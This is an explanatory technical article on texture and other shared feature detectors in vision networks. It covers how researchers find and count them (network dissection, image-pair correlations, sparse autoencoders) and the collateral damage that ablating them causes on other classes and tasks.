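# Shared feature detectors in vision networks, such as texture units, and the side effects of removing them

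## What is a shared feature detector, and what does removing one mean?

A vision network is a trained program that turns the pixels of an image into an answer, such as the label "zebra" or a map of distances. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers, some of which rise and fall with a recognisable pattern in the image, such as an edge, a wheel or a patch of fur. A part of the network that responds reliably to one such pattern is a feature detector, and it is shared if more than one of the network's answers depends on it. For example, a stripe detector can help the network tell a zebra from a horse and a pedestrian crossing from bare road.

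People remove parts of trained networks to find out what those parts do, to save computation, or to make a model forget something. Removing a shared detector can also worsen answers that they didn't intend to change. Researchers have measured this side effect mostly for network parts in general, and few experiments single out the parts that respond to textures and materials.

### From pixels to units

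A colour image enters the network as a block of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue). The classic way to process such a block is with a convolutional layer. In an example from *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), the image is 32 by 32 pixels, so the block is 32×32×3. A filter is a smaller block of learned weights, here 5×5×3. The layer lays the filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each of the filter's 75 weights by the number underneath, sums the products and adds a learned number called the bias. The resulting number measures how well the spot matches the filter.

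The filter then slides along and the layer repeats the sum. A window five pixels wide fits into a row of 32 pixels in 28 positions (32 − 5 + 1), so one filter yields a 28×28 grid of numbers, its activation map. Six filters yield six maps. Most networks then replace every negative number with zero, a step that goes by the name ReLU. Altogether, the activation of filter $k$ at position $p$ is

$$a_k(p)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{i=1}^{75} w_{k,i}\,x_i(p)\Big),$$

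where the $x_i(p)$ are the 75 numbers under the filter, the $w_{k,i}$ its weights and $b_k$ its bias. The next layer takes the stack of six maps as its input, and its filters are therefore six numbers deep. That depth lets a later filter respond to combinations of earlier patterns.

The network learns these filters during training, which adjusts the weights to improve its answers. First-layer filters often match oriented edges and opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Since 2021, transformers, a design from language processing, have displaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision. But many of the removal experiments used convolutional networks, and their vocabulary comes from those networks.

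The central term, "unit", has several meanings. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a unit is one convolutional filter, also called a channel, with a signal at every position of the image. Layers without a spatial grid have plain neurons instead, each with one number per image, and *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit" for both. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any single number that a network computes from its input. This includes directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons, and the entries of a sparse autoencoder (a second model that rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few learned patterns). The narrow sense is more useful for removal experiments, because most of them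 switch off whole channels or neurons. A direction that responds to stripes is also a feature detector, but switching it off means altering many channels or neurons at once.

### Texture, material and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere in it, so that one patch looks much like the next. A picture crammed with bottles is therefore a texture, though a single bottle is not. They define "object shape" as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside its outline. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, use "shape" to mean only the flat silhouette, so the two papers' results about shape are not quite about the same thing.

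The distinction matters because vision networks use texture. Geirhos and colleagues put the texture of elephant skin on a picture of a cat, and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, ranked "Indian elephant" first. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture in such mixed images, 77.9% of ResNet-50's matched the texture, while 95.9% of people's matched the shape. Texture detectors therefore probably contribute a good deal to classification in networks of this kind, but a preference in the final answer does not show which units produce it.

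A surface's texture is distinct from its material. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015), in *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, collected 47 words for the look of a surface, such as "banded", "veined" and "zigzagged", and compared them with the names of materials. Leaves and marble can both be veined, though plenty of marble is not. In 1,000 photographs of ten materials, knowing whether one of these words applied revealed little about the material, and vice versa. On average, either one removed at most about 14% of the uncertainty about the other. The term "texture detector" loosely covers both a unit for stripes and a unit for fur. The stripe unit is presumably more widely useful, since stripes appear on hides, shirts and roads, but this is an untested guess.

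### What "shared" can mean

Three different arrangements go by the name of sharing, and evidence about one does not automatically hold for the others.

The simplest kind of sharing is between the classes of a single classifier, which computes a score for every label from the same units but with different weights. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe a bed unit in a place-recognition network that both "bedroom" and "youth hostel" depend on. They also found a wheel unit in an object-recognition network, shared by several classes with wheels.

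Outputs that engineers train together can also share feature detectors. One stack of layers, the backbone, processes the image once, and separate small networks (heads) turn the result into, say, a depth map and an outline of each object. This arrangement is usually called hard parameter sharing, and *M2H* (2025) credits it to Caruana. In the notation of *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), all tasks use the layers $\Theta$, and each task $i$ adds its own layers $\theta_i$ after them. During training, the errors from every task feed back into $\Theta$, so all the tasks shape the backbone's units at once. The tasks can require conflicting changes to these units, and a task may then do worse than it would have done alone ("negative transfer").

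Some designs of this type also connect the heads to each other. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), which compares 64 backbones on finding trees and estimating depth, omits these connections because they would give the backbone a second way to influence each result. Connections between heads also make it hard to tell whether removing a unit harmed the depth map directly or through its effect on the tree outlines.

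In the remaining arrangement, the backbone is already trained when the new tasks arrive. Engineers freeze its weights and train only a small model, called a read-out, on its activations. *MANTLE* (2026), a system for planetary exploration, keeps an unchanged backbone on board so that engineers on Earth can train more heads and send them up later. *IRIS* (2026) compares frozen backbones on nine tasks. For several of these tasks, including depth, the read-out is a single 1×1 convolution, which can only take weighted sums of the units at each position. Islam and colleagues use a larger read-out, with three convolutional layers, to recover the outlines of objects from networks trained only to name the objects.

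The frozen backbone's units were not trained on the new tasks. A successful read-out shows that their activations contain usable information, which is weaker than showing that joint training produces units both tasks use. The read-out's size also matters, because a larger one can do more of the computation itself.

Engineers accept this entanglement partly for speed. In *Visual Perception Engine* (2025), a system for robots, one backbone with several heads ran up to 2.3 times as fast as separate complete models. But a shared backbone does not guarantee that the heads share any particular unit, because two heads can take input from the same layer and put all their weight on different channels. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

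### Ablation, pruning and collateral damage

Ablation means switching off chosen units in a trained network without changing anything else. Zhou and colleagues set a unit's weights and bias to zero. Bau and colleagues force its output to zero, which has the same effect in a plain convolutional layer. Neither group retrains the network afterwards, so the drop in accuracy measures how much the existing network relies on the unit.

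A unit can also be fixed at a value other than zero. Morcos and colleagues tried each unit's mean activation over the training images. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, this was significantly more damaging than zeroing. Li and Subramani (2026), who work on language models, point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that zero is an arbitrary value and may not be neutral for the rest of the network. Other researchers in that field substitute the unit's value on a different input, or the constant that does the model least harm. In Li and Subramani's tests on whole attention heads and layer blocks, the accuracy drops from zeroing and from using the mean were closely correlated (0.97). The choice of value seems to matter in some networks and hardly at all in others, and a badly chosen value can cause distortions of its own.

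Pruning permanently removes weights or units to make a network smaller, and the network is usually retrained afterwards. Bau and colleagues cite compression studies in which networks lost many units but regained their overall accuracy with retraining. This is consistent with a large drop in accuracy under ablation, because retraining lets the remaining units take over what the removed ones did. Accuracy after pruning and retraining therefore indicates whether the smaller network can do the task. Ablation leaves out the retraining, so accuracy afterwards indicates whether the original network was using the unit.

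Collateral damage is the loss on tasks or classes other than the one the removal was aimed at. Li and Subramani's measure of the effect of one task's parts on another carries over directly to vision. Write $\mathrm{acc}_A(\varnothing)$ for the accuracy on task $A$ with the network intact, and $\mathrm{acc}_A(S_B)$ for the accuracy after removing the set of units $S_B$ chosen for their importance to task $B$. Then

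$$\Delta_A^B=\mathrm{acc}_A(\varnothing)-\mathrm{acc}_A(S_B).$$

This is the intended effect when $A$ and $B$ are the same task, and collateral damage when they are different. Removing any parts should be expected to cause some loss, so Li and Subramani also remove a random set of the same size for comparison.

Within one classifier, doing the same subtraction separately for each class gives what Zhou and colleagues call the class accuracy drop. When every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the class drops, so a large drop in one class may barely affect overall accuracy. In a classifier with 365 classes, one class's accuracy can fall from 50% to 0% and lower the overall accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points.

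### The stripe unit

A toy network with three units shows how the damage comes about. One unit responds to stripes, one to the shape of a horse and one to road surface. Each is 1 when its pattern is present and 0 otherwise. Two outputs read them:

- Animal output: zebra = 2·stripe + horse-shape; horse = 2·horse-shape.
- Road output: crossing = 2·stripe + road; plain road = 2·road.

In each case the higher score wins. Now suppose that somebody wants to disable "zebra" and sets the stripe unit to zero.

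| Image | Scores before | Answer before | Scores after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | zebra 3, horse 2 | zebra | zebra 1, horse 2 | horse |
| Horse | zebra 1, horse 2 | horse | zebra 1, horse 2 | horse |
| Crossing | crossing 3, plain road 2 | crossing | crossing 1, plain road 2 | plain road |
| Plain road | crossing 1, plain road 2 | plain road | crossing 1, plain road 2 | plain road |

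Removing the detector eliminates "zebra", as intended, and leaves "horse" unchanged. But it also lowers the "crossing" score from 3 to 1, below the plain road score of 2, so the network now classifies every pedestrian crossing as plain road. With equal numbers of the two road images, the road output's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. This loss is all collateral damage and is confined to the crossing class. The arithmetic is the same whether the two outputs were trained together or the road output was added later to a frozen backbone.

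Fixing the unit at its mean gives a different result. If the four kinds of image are equally common, the mean is 0.5. "Zebra" and "horse" then both score 2 on zebra and horse pictures, and every picture produces a tie. If stripes were slightly more common, the striped answer would always win, and the network would get "horse" and "plain road" pictures wrong instead.

Retraining only the two outputs could not repair the zeroed network, because a zebra and a horse now produce exactly the same activations and no choice of output weights can separate them. Retraining would have to turn some unit in the backbone into a new stripe detector. The network could then recognize the crossing again, but "zebra" would probably become learnable again too, which is welcome after pruning but defeats the purpose if the aim was to forget zebras.

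A narrower alternative is to change the animal output's weight on the stripe unit from 2 to 0, which lowers "zebra" to 1 and leaves "crossing" at 3. The drawback is that the stripe unit still works, so anyone who trains a new read-out on the backbone can recover "zebra". Real networks are more complicated than this example. Their units take graded values, and Bau and colleagues found several units for the same concept within a single layer, so losing one may be less drastic than losing the only stripe unit is here.

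## How are texture detectors found, and how many are there?

The oldest way to find a stripe detector is to look at the pictures that activate each unit most strongly and decide what they have in common. This is slow because the last stage of ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 units, so researchers have automated the search. Their counts of texture units depend heavily on the method. Some detectors don't correspond to any single unit, and researchers look for those with a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder.

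### Network dissection

The best-known automatic method comes from *Network Dissection*, a 2017 conference paper by Bau, Zhou and colleagues. The method treats each unit's output as an outline of one concept in a picture, then compares the outlines with human labels.

The labels come from Broden, which combines five existing collections. It covers Cimpoi and colleagues' 47 texture words, 32 materials and 11 colours, plus hundreds of objects, object parts and scenes. Most of the labels mark exact pixels, but a texture label applies to a whole photograph.

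For each unit $k$, the procedure is:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the trained network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over all images: $P(a_k > T_k)=0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labels and keep the region that reaches the threshold. This region is the mask $M_k(x)$.
4. For every concept $c$, with labelled region $L_c(x)$, divide the overlap of mask and label by their combined area, after summing each over the images:

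$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept and gets its name.

The sums in step 4 include only images with at least one label from the concept's category, so a unit's score for "banded" depends only on the texture photographs.

Suppose that the 47 textures are equally common, so that each fills about 2.1% of the area of the texture photographs, and that a unit is active on 0.5% of that area. A unit that was active only on its own texture would score about 0.23, because its small mask can't fill whole photographs. A unit that was active at random would score about 0.004. The cut-off of 0.04 is about ten times that chance level. To reach it, roughly a fifth of the unit's active area has to fall on the right texture, so a "banded" detector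 can pass with four-fifths of its active area on other textures. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

### Texture units by layer and by training task

Bau and colleagues first applied the method to AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. Colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the work, also give counts from human judges, who described the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise places:

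| Layer | All units | Units with a valid description | Texture units | Material units | Object units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 53 | 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 64 | 2 | 109 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 72 | 9 | 127 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 23 | 8 | 114 |

Early layers specialise in textures only in relative terms. The number of texture units peaks in the fourth layer, and their share of all units stays between 17% and 21% until it drops to 9% in the fifth. The bigger change is that object units become common in deeper layers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which uses a different automatic labelling method, also reports relatively more texture and colour concepts in lower layers.

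The human judges also checked the automatic labels. They saw fifteen image patches that strongly activated a unit and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. For texture units in the fifth layer, they accepted 39% of the labels from network dissection, against 75% for object units. They accepted 96% of the descriptions that other people had written for the same texture units, so the units had a recognisable pattern that the automatic labels often missed. Some mismatches arise because textures and things are hard to separate. People described one fourth-layer unit as a detector of windows, while the best match in Broden was "chequered". They described another as "horizontal lines", while its automatic label was "crosswalk".

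The number of texture detectors also depends on how a network is trained. Bau and colleagues compared AlexNets trained on human labels with AlexNets trained on tasks that need no labels, such as adding colour to grey photographs or tracking patches through a video. The networks trained without labels had many texture detectors in their last convolutional layer but relatively few object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that texture may be enough for these tasks, and that units come to represent whatever the task requires. The network that coloured photographs fits this explanation, since it saw only grey inputs and had almost no colour detectors. In a network trained to recognise places, leaving out dropout (randomly silencing units during training) also produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

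In 2020, Bau and colleagues dissected VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, after training on 365 kinds of place. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 70, made up of 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The threshold kept the top 1% of activations instead of the earlier 0.5%, and a separate segmentation model now supplied the labels. That model's 1,825 concepts covered objects, parts, materials and colours, but not textures such as "striped". A stripe unit could therefore only get some other label or none at all, so the 12 materials are not an estimate of how many textures the layer detects.

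A fixed vocabulary limits which concepts a method can find. CLIP-Dissect, which *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies to vision transformers, makes the vocabulary easier to extend. The researcher supplies a list of words and a set of unlabeled images, and the method gives each unit the word that best matches its most activating images. Including "striped" requires adding one word to the list, rather than outlining thousands of new examples. The method still can't find concepts that the word list doesn't cover. A unit can also get a poor label, so *From Colors to Classes* keeps only labels whose similarity score passes a threshold.

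### Counting with image pairs

None of the versions of network dissection described so far can count shape units, because Broden has no labels for shape. Islam and colleagues used a method that doesn't require naming patterns. Esser, Rombach and Ommer introduced it in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020) to estimate how much of a layer to assign to each concept.

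Islam and colleagues used a style-transfer program to repaint photographs of single objects, each in five textures. This let them form two kinds of image pair. A texture pair shows objects of different classes in the same texture, such as a bird and a car that both look woven. A shape pair shows the same photograph repainted in two textures.

If a unit responds to texture, its activations on the two halves of a texture pair should rise and fall together over many pairs. The correlation measures this:

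$$\rho_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i^a,z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i^a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i^b)}},$$

where $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ are unit $i$'s activations on the two images. What Islam and colleagues really want is the mutual information, meaning how much one activation reveals about the other. This is hard to estimate directly, but if the unit's activations follow a bell curve, the correlation gives a lower bound:

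$$\mathrm{MI}(z_i^a,z_i^b)\ \ge\ -\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_i^2).$$

With natural logarithms, the bound is 0 for a correlation of 0, about 0.14 for 0.5 and about 0.83 for 0.9. Activations that have passed through ReLU are never negative, so they can't follow a bell curve exactly. Islam and colleagues argue that the resulting errors should cancel when they compare shape with texture in the same network.

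The bound justifies using correlations, but the count itself uses the correlations directly. Adding up $\rho_i$ over all $N$ units gives one score for texture and one for shape. A third score, set to $N$, stands for everything else, the "residual". The units are then divided among the three in proportion to the exponentials of their scores:

$$N_k=N\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_{\text{texture}}}+e^{s_{\text{shape}}}+e^{s_{\text{residual}}}}.$$

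This formula can't produce the published counts if taken literally. In a layer of 2,048 units, even an average correlation of 0.9 gives a score of about 1,843, and $e^{1843}$ is negligible next to $e^{2048}$, so the residual's share would be virtually the whole layer. The scores must have been on a smaller scale, and the choice of scale affects the counts. At any scale, the formula divides the whole layer into shares, so "692 texture units" is the size of the texture share, not a count of particular units that passed a test.

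There is some evidence that the shares are meaningful. Esser and colleagues tried the method on coloured handwritten digits, with 64 activations per network. In a network trained to reproduce the whole picture, the method assigned 19 dimensions to colour and 12 to the digit. As one would hope, it assigned fewer to colour (11) and more to the digit (22) in a network trained only to name the digit.

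Islam and colleagues found 692 texture units and 349 shape units among the 2,048 in the fifth and last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, leaving 1,007 in the residual. The share of texture units falls from 42.2% in the first stage to 37.9% in the fourth and 33.8% in the fifth, while the share of shape units rises from 12.5% in the first to 17.0% in the fifth. Deeper versions of the network have slightly fewer texture units and more shape units in the last stage.

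Changing the training images can reverse the balance between texture and shape units. After training on a version of ImageNet with repainted textures, ResNet-50 had 477 texture units and 536 shape units. Almost all of this change was in the last two of the five stages. Early layers seem to have a similar share of texture units whether or not texture helps with the final answer.

BagNets are a useful check on the method. They are modified ResNet-50s that can only use small patches of the image, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, so they can't classify an object by its overall outline. As expected, they have more texture units and fewer shape units than an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNet-9, with the smallest patches, has 841 texture units and 276 shape units.

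### Why the counts disagree

Islam and colleagues also ran network dissection on the same networks, each with 2,048 units in the last stage:

| Network | Texture units (image pairs) | Shape units (image pairs) | Texture, material and colour units (network dissection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 661 | 371 | 433 |
| ResNet-101 | 667 | 365 | 481 |
| ResNet-50 | 692 | 349 | 499 |
| BagNet-33 | 825 | 284 | 592 |
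| BagNet-17 | 839 | 278 | 623 |
| BagNet-9 | 841 | 276 | 537 |

In ResNet-50, network dissection finds 499 units, while the method using image pairs finds 692. The real gap is probably wider, because the 499 include detectors for materials and colours as well as for textures in the narrow sense.

Islam and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. First, both methods depend on chosen settings, which are the 0.5% threshold and the 0.04 cut-off in one, and the residual score and the conversion to shares in the other. Second, "texture" means 47 named patterns in Broden, but in the image pairs it means whatever the two repainted pictures have in common. That probably includes their colours, since repainting two pictures in the same texture tends to give them similar colours.

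The methods also treat mixed units differently. Network dissection gives each unit one label, so a unit that responds to fur but matches "cat" slightly better counts only as an object detector. With image pairs, the same unit can raise both the texture and shape scores.

The two methods mostly agree on which networks have more texture units. Shallower ResNets have more than deeper ones, and BagNets have more than ResNets. The exception is BagNet-9, in which network dissection finds fewer texture units than in the other BagNets. Islam and colleagues suggest that a 9-pixel patch may be too small to show some of Broden's textures. The comparisons between networks are therefore more trustworthy than any single total. It's reasonable to believe that a large minority of ResNet-50's last-stage units carry information about texture, but not to treat 499 or 692 as the true count.

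### Detectors that are not single units

Both methods look at one unit at a time. To test whether this is justified, Bau and colleagues "rotated" the fifth layer of AlexNet, replacing its 256 activations with 256 random mixtures of them. The next layer can undo the mixing exactly, so the rotated network can give the same outputs as before, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units therefore match human concepts much better than random mixtures do, which supports studying units individually. The experiment also shows that a network can keep all its information about stripes without having a stripe unit.

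One remedy is to search for better directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns 512 directions in ResNet-18 and scores them by network dissection with the usual cut-off of 0.04. The 407 directions that pass cover 269 concepts, including 22 textures and 4 materials.

The more common tool today is the sparse autoencoder. Suppose that a layer produces a list $x$ of 768 activations for each patch of an image. The autoencoder converts the list into a longer one, $z$, with perhaps 3,072 entries, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

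$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j z_j\,w_j.$$

Each $w_j$ is a direction in the layer's activations, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and directions to make $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The original version penalises large entries:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|.$$

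A popular variant, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Either way, the autoencoder represents each patch with a few directions, which researchers hope will match concepts like "stripes" and "fur". The dictionary can be larger than the layer because networks seem to store more features than they have units (superposition). Training uses no concept labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each dictionary entry responds to.

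Several recent studies compare the entries with human labels. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searches the activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer, for the concepts labelled in ADE20K, a dataset of scene images with outlined contents. Sparse autoencoders recovered these concepts better than three older methods of decomposing activations on almost every measure.

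Entries do less well when compared with supervised read-outs. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, also used ADE20K, but with the earlier transformer DINOv2. For each class, they compared the F1 score of the entry that detected it best with that of a linear probe trained on the labels. The F1 score accounts for both missed patches and false alarms. With TopK, the best entry reached 57.5% of the probe's score, so no single entry captured all the information about the class that was in the layer. An entry for "grass" typically missed parts of the lawn, which other entries detected instead.

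Mencattini and colleagues attribute part of this to the training objective, which handles each patch separately even though grass, for example, usually continues into the next patch. Rewarding agreement between neighbouring patches raised the figure to 65.4% but made the reconstruction less accurate. This problem should matter especially for textures, because they extend over a region.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, come closer to testing texture. They used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, including the colours and patterns of body parts, and found that one attribute often needs several entries. "Striped belly" may split into an entry for stripes and an entry for bellies, for example. Groups of up to three entries, counted as active when any member was active, matched the labels better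 than single entries did. This rule suits a concept spread over several specialised entries better than it suits "striped belly", which needs both entries to be active at once. All the autoencoders still matched the labels much less well than a linear probe did.

A match with labels can also be a coincidence of the data, for example if striped birds tend to sit on branches. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and checked whether the matching entries switched on. With TopK autoencoders, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better, up to 2,048 entries, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

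*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on textures. It tests dictionaries on the same 47 texture words as Broden. For each texture, it picks the entry that best separates that texture from the other 46 and scores the entry by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.02 for guessing. On DINOv2, single entries detected textures imperfectly, with several of the seven methods scoring about 0.5. With five entries, those methods scored between 0.6 and 0.7.

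Choi and colleagues also trained each kind of autoencoder more than once on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. They paired the directions from different runs and measured their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. On DINOv2, the average was 0.73 for TopK and 0.50 for a variant with nested dictionaries. It rose to 0.84 with their own method, which finds the entries for each input by optimisation instead of in a single pass. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) treat entries only as "candidate" features because they may split, mix or change between runs.

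Sparse autoencoders therefore don't settle how many texture detectors a network has. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger one can divide "striped" into more entries without any change in the network. Because of this splitting, switching off the entry labelled "striped" may leave much of the network's information about stripes in place.

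## Do different tasks really use the same detectors?

A detector that a network learns for one task is often useful for another. By 2014, researchers had shown this for networks that name objects. It is less clear how much two tasks share when a network could give each its own detectors, because a task doesn't necessarily use every detector that would help. Researchers can study both questions without removing anything from the network.

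### Reusing features for a new task

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured layer by layer how useful features learned for one task are for another. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of network A, froze them and trained new layers on top to recognise the classes in B. If the new network was as accurate as the one trained only on B, the copied layers were general, at least for these two tasks.

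The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Copying a third caused a slight drop in accuracy, and copying four to seven caused a larger one. Accuracy also fell in a control with no change of task, in which Yosinski and colleagues copied and froze layers of network B and retrained the rest on the same task. This happened when they split the network in the middle, especially after the fourth or fifth layer. Neighbouring layers had apparently adjusted to each other during training in a way that new upper layers couldn't relearn. This accounts for most of the loss at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, the main cause is that the features suit the old classes better than the new ones.

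Random halves of ImageNet are similar tasks, since each contains about half of the cat classes. A harder test put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other. When seven layers were copied from one task's network to the other's, accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 8% for the random halves. Even features from the distant task were better than random filters, which left the network near chance when used in three or more layers. How general a feature is therefore depends on the pair of tasks as well as on the layer.

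All of these tasks involved naming things. In *Deep Filter Banks for Texture Recognition and Segmentation*, Cimpoi, Maji and Vedaldi (2014) reused object features to recognise textures and materials. They took a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet and, without changing its weights, computed a Fisher vector from the activations of its last convolutional layer. A Fisher vector is a long list of numbers that summarises which activations occur in a region but not where. A linear classifier used it to choose the label. They compared this method with using a later, fully connected layer, which preserves more of an object's layout, and with SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edges.

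| Task | SIFT | Fully connected layer | Last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 materials | 59.8% | 77.4% | 79.8% |
| 47 texture words | 58.6% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 54.9% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| 200 bird species | 17.5% | 54.6% | 66.7% |

The same filters worked well for all four tasks. In a smaller network with five convolutional layers, accuracy rose with each layer. This is compatible with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that early layers are the most general, because a general feature need not be very informative. An edge filter, for example, is of some use for almost any task but is not enough for most.

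Cimpoi and colleagues compared a network trained on objects with one of the same design trained on places. When they used features from the fully connected layer to recognise indoor scenes, the place network scored 65.0% and the object network 58.6%. With features from the convolutional layer, the place network lost its advantage, scoring 67.6% against 69.7%. They tentatively suggest that this is because convolutional layers are less specific to one dataset than the layers after them.

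These classifiers weigh all the filters at once, so we can't tell from their accuracy which filters matter for texture. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained a separate read-out on a frozen AlexNet for each of 1,189 concepts from the Broden dataset, including its textures and materials. They then kept only the filters with the largest weights and retrained the read-out, to find out how many filters each concept needs. Detecting whether a picture contained a concept took about 15 of the fifth layer's 256 filters for scenes, and up to about 50 for most other types of concept. Eight filters were enough to outline a material.

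If each of the 1,189 concepts used 15 filters, the average filter would serve about 70 concepts, so concepts would have to share filters. Fong and Vedaldi found that filters often help encode several concepts. However, a read-out can also put weight on a filter that merely tends to be active in pictures containing the concept.

Bau and colleagues provide a cleaner example, in which the read-out is a single threshold. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their place-recognition network responds to airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the network's training labels. Five of the places are related to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but pictures of them don't always show an airplane. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, which has different pictures and classes. They counted a picture as an airplane if the unit's highest activation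 was above 23.4. This separated "airliner" and "warplane" from the other classes with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else) of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A threshold does almost no computation, so the airplane detector must already have been in the network. But the detector would be a poor way to search ImageNet for airplanes. If it is right 85.6% of the time both on pictures with airplanes and on pictures without them, and all 1,000 classes are equally common, only about one in 85 pictures above the threshold shows an airplane. The test also covers only one unit, which detects an object rather than a texture.

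Trying a detector on new pictures can also expose a wrong label. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, trained networks that split into parallel branches, called experts, after a few common layers. One expert appeared to prefer deer on a dataset with ten classes, but when tested on pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, it turned out to prefer a grainy texture that the deer pictures shared. An expert is much larger than a unit, but the same mistake is possible with units. Someone who takes a texture detector for a deer detector will probably overlook the other classes and tasks that depend on it.

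### Two tasks trained together

A task added after training must use the features the network already has. When a network trains on two tasks together, it can develop units that serve both or reserve some for each. In *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017) investigated which of these happens. They wanted to understand why the brain uses partly separate pathways for recognising an object and reaching for it, and suspected that such pathways arise because the tasks are unrelated.

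Researchers trained two versions of AlexNet on the same set of about half a million ImageNet photographs. Each photograph belonged to one of 234 fine classes, which were grouped into 15 coarse ones. Each photograph also had one of 15 three-letter combinations pasted onto it in a random size, colour and position. Both networks had to name the fine class. The "related" network also had to name the coarse class, while the "unrelated" network had to identify the letters. Because both networks saw the same pictures, any difference in how much they shared detectors between tasks should come from the tasks themselves, apart from chance differences between training runs.

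Both networks learned their tasks well. The related network's top five guesses left out the right fine class for 14.0% of the test pictures and the right coarse class for 2.9%. The unrelated network's figures were 15.2% for fine classes and 4.9% for letters.

Scholte and colleagues then measured how much each unit contributed to each task. They chose not to set units to zero, because the next layer can still treat a zero as information. Instead, they replaced a unit's weights and bias with random values drawn from a bell curve around the learned ones. They did this 100 times and averaged the network's outputs. If $p$ is the original probability of the correct class and $p'$ the average probability with the random values, the unit's contribution for that picture is

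$$\left|\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}-\log_2\frac{p'}{1-p'}\right|.$$

If the random values lower the probability of "poodle" from 0.9 to 0.8, the odds fall from 9 to 4, and the contribution is 1.17. Scholte and colleagues scored a whole task by averaging the contributions over more than 500 test pictures and over the task's classes, leaving out wrong predictions.

The vertical bars mean that a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 would also count as 1.17, so the measure shows how strongly a unit influences a task, whether or not it helps. The bell curve has a variance of 1, which is probably large compared with the learned weights. In effect, the method compares a working unit with one that outputs noise, so its results may not match those of switching the unit off.

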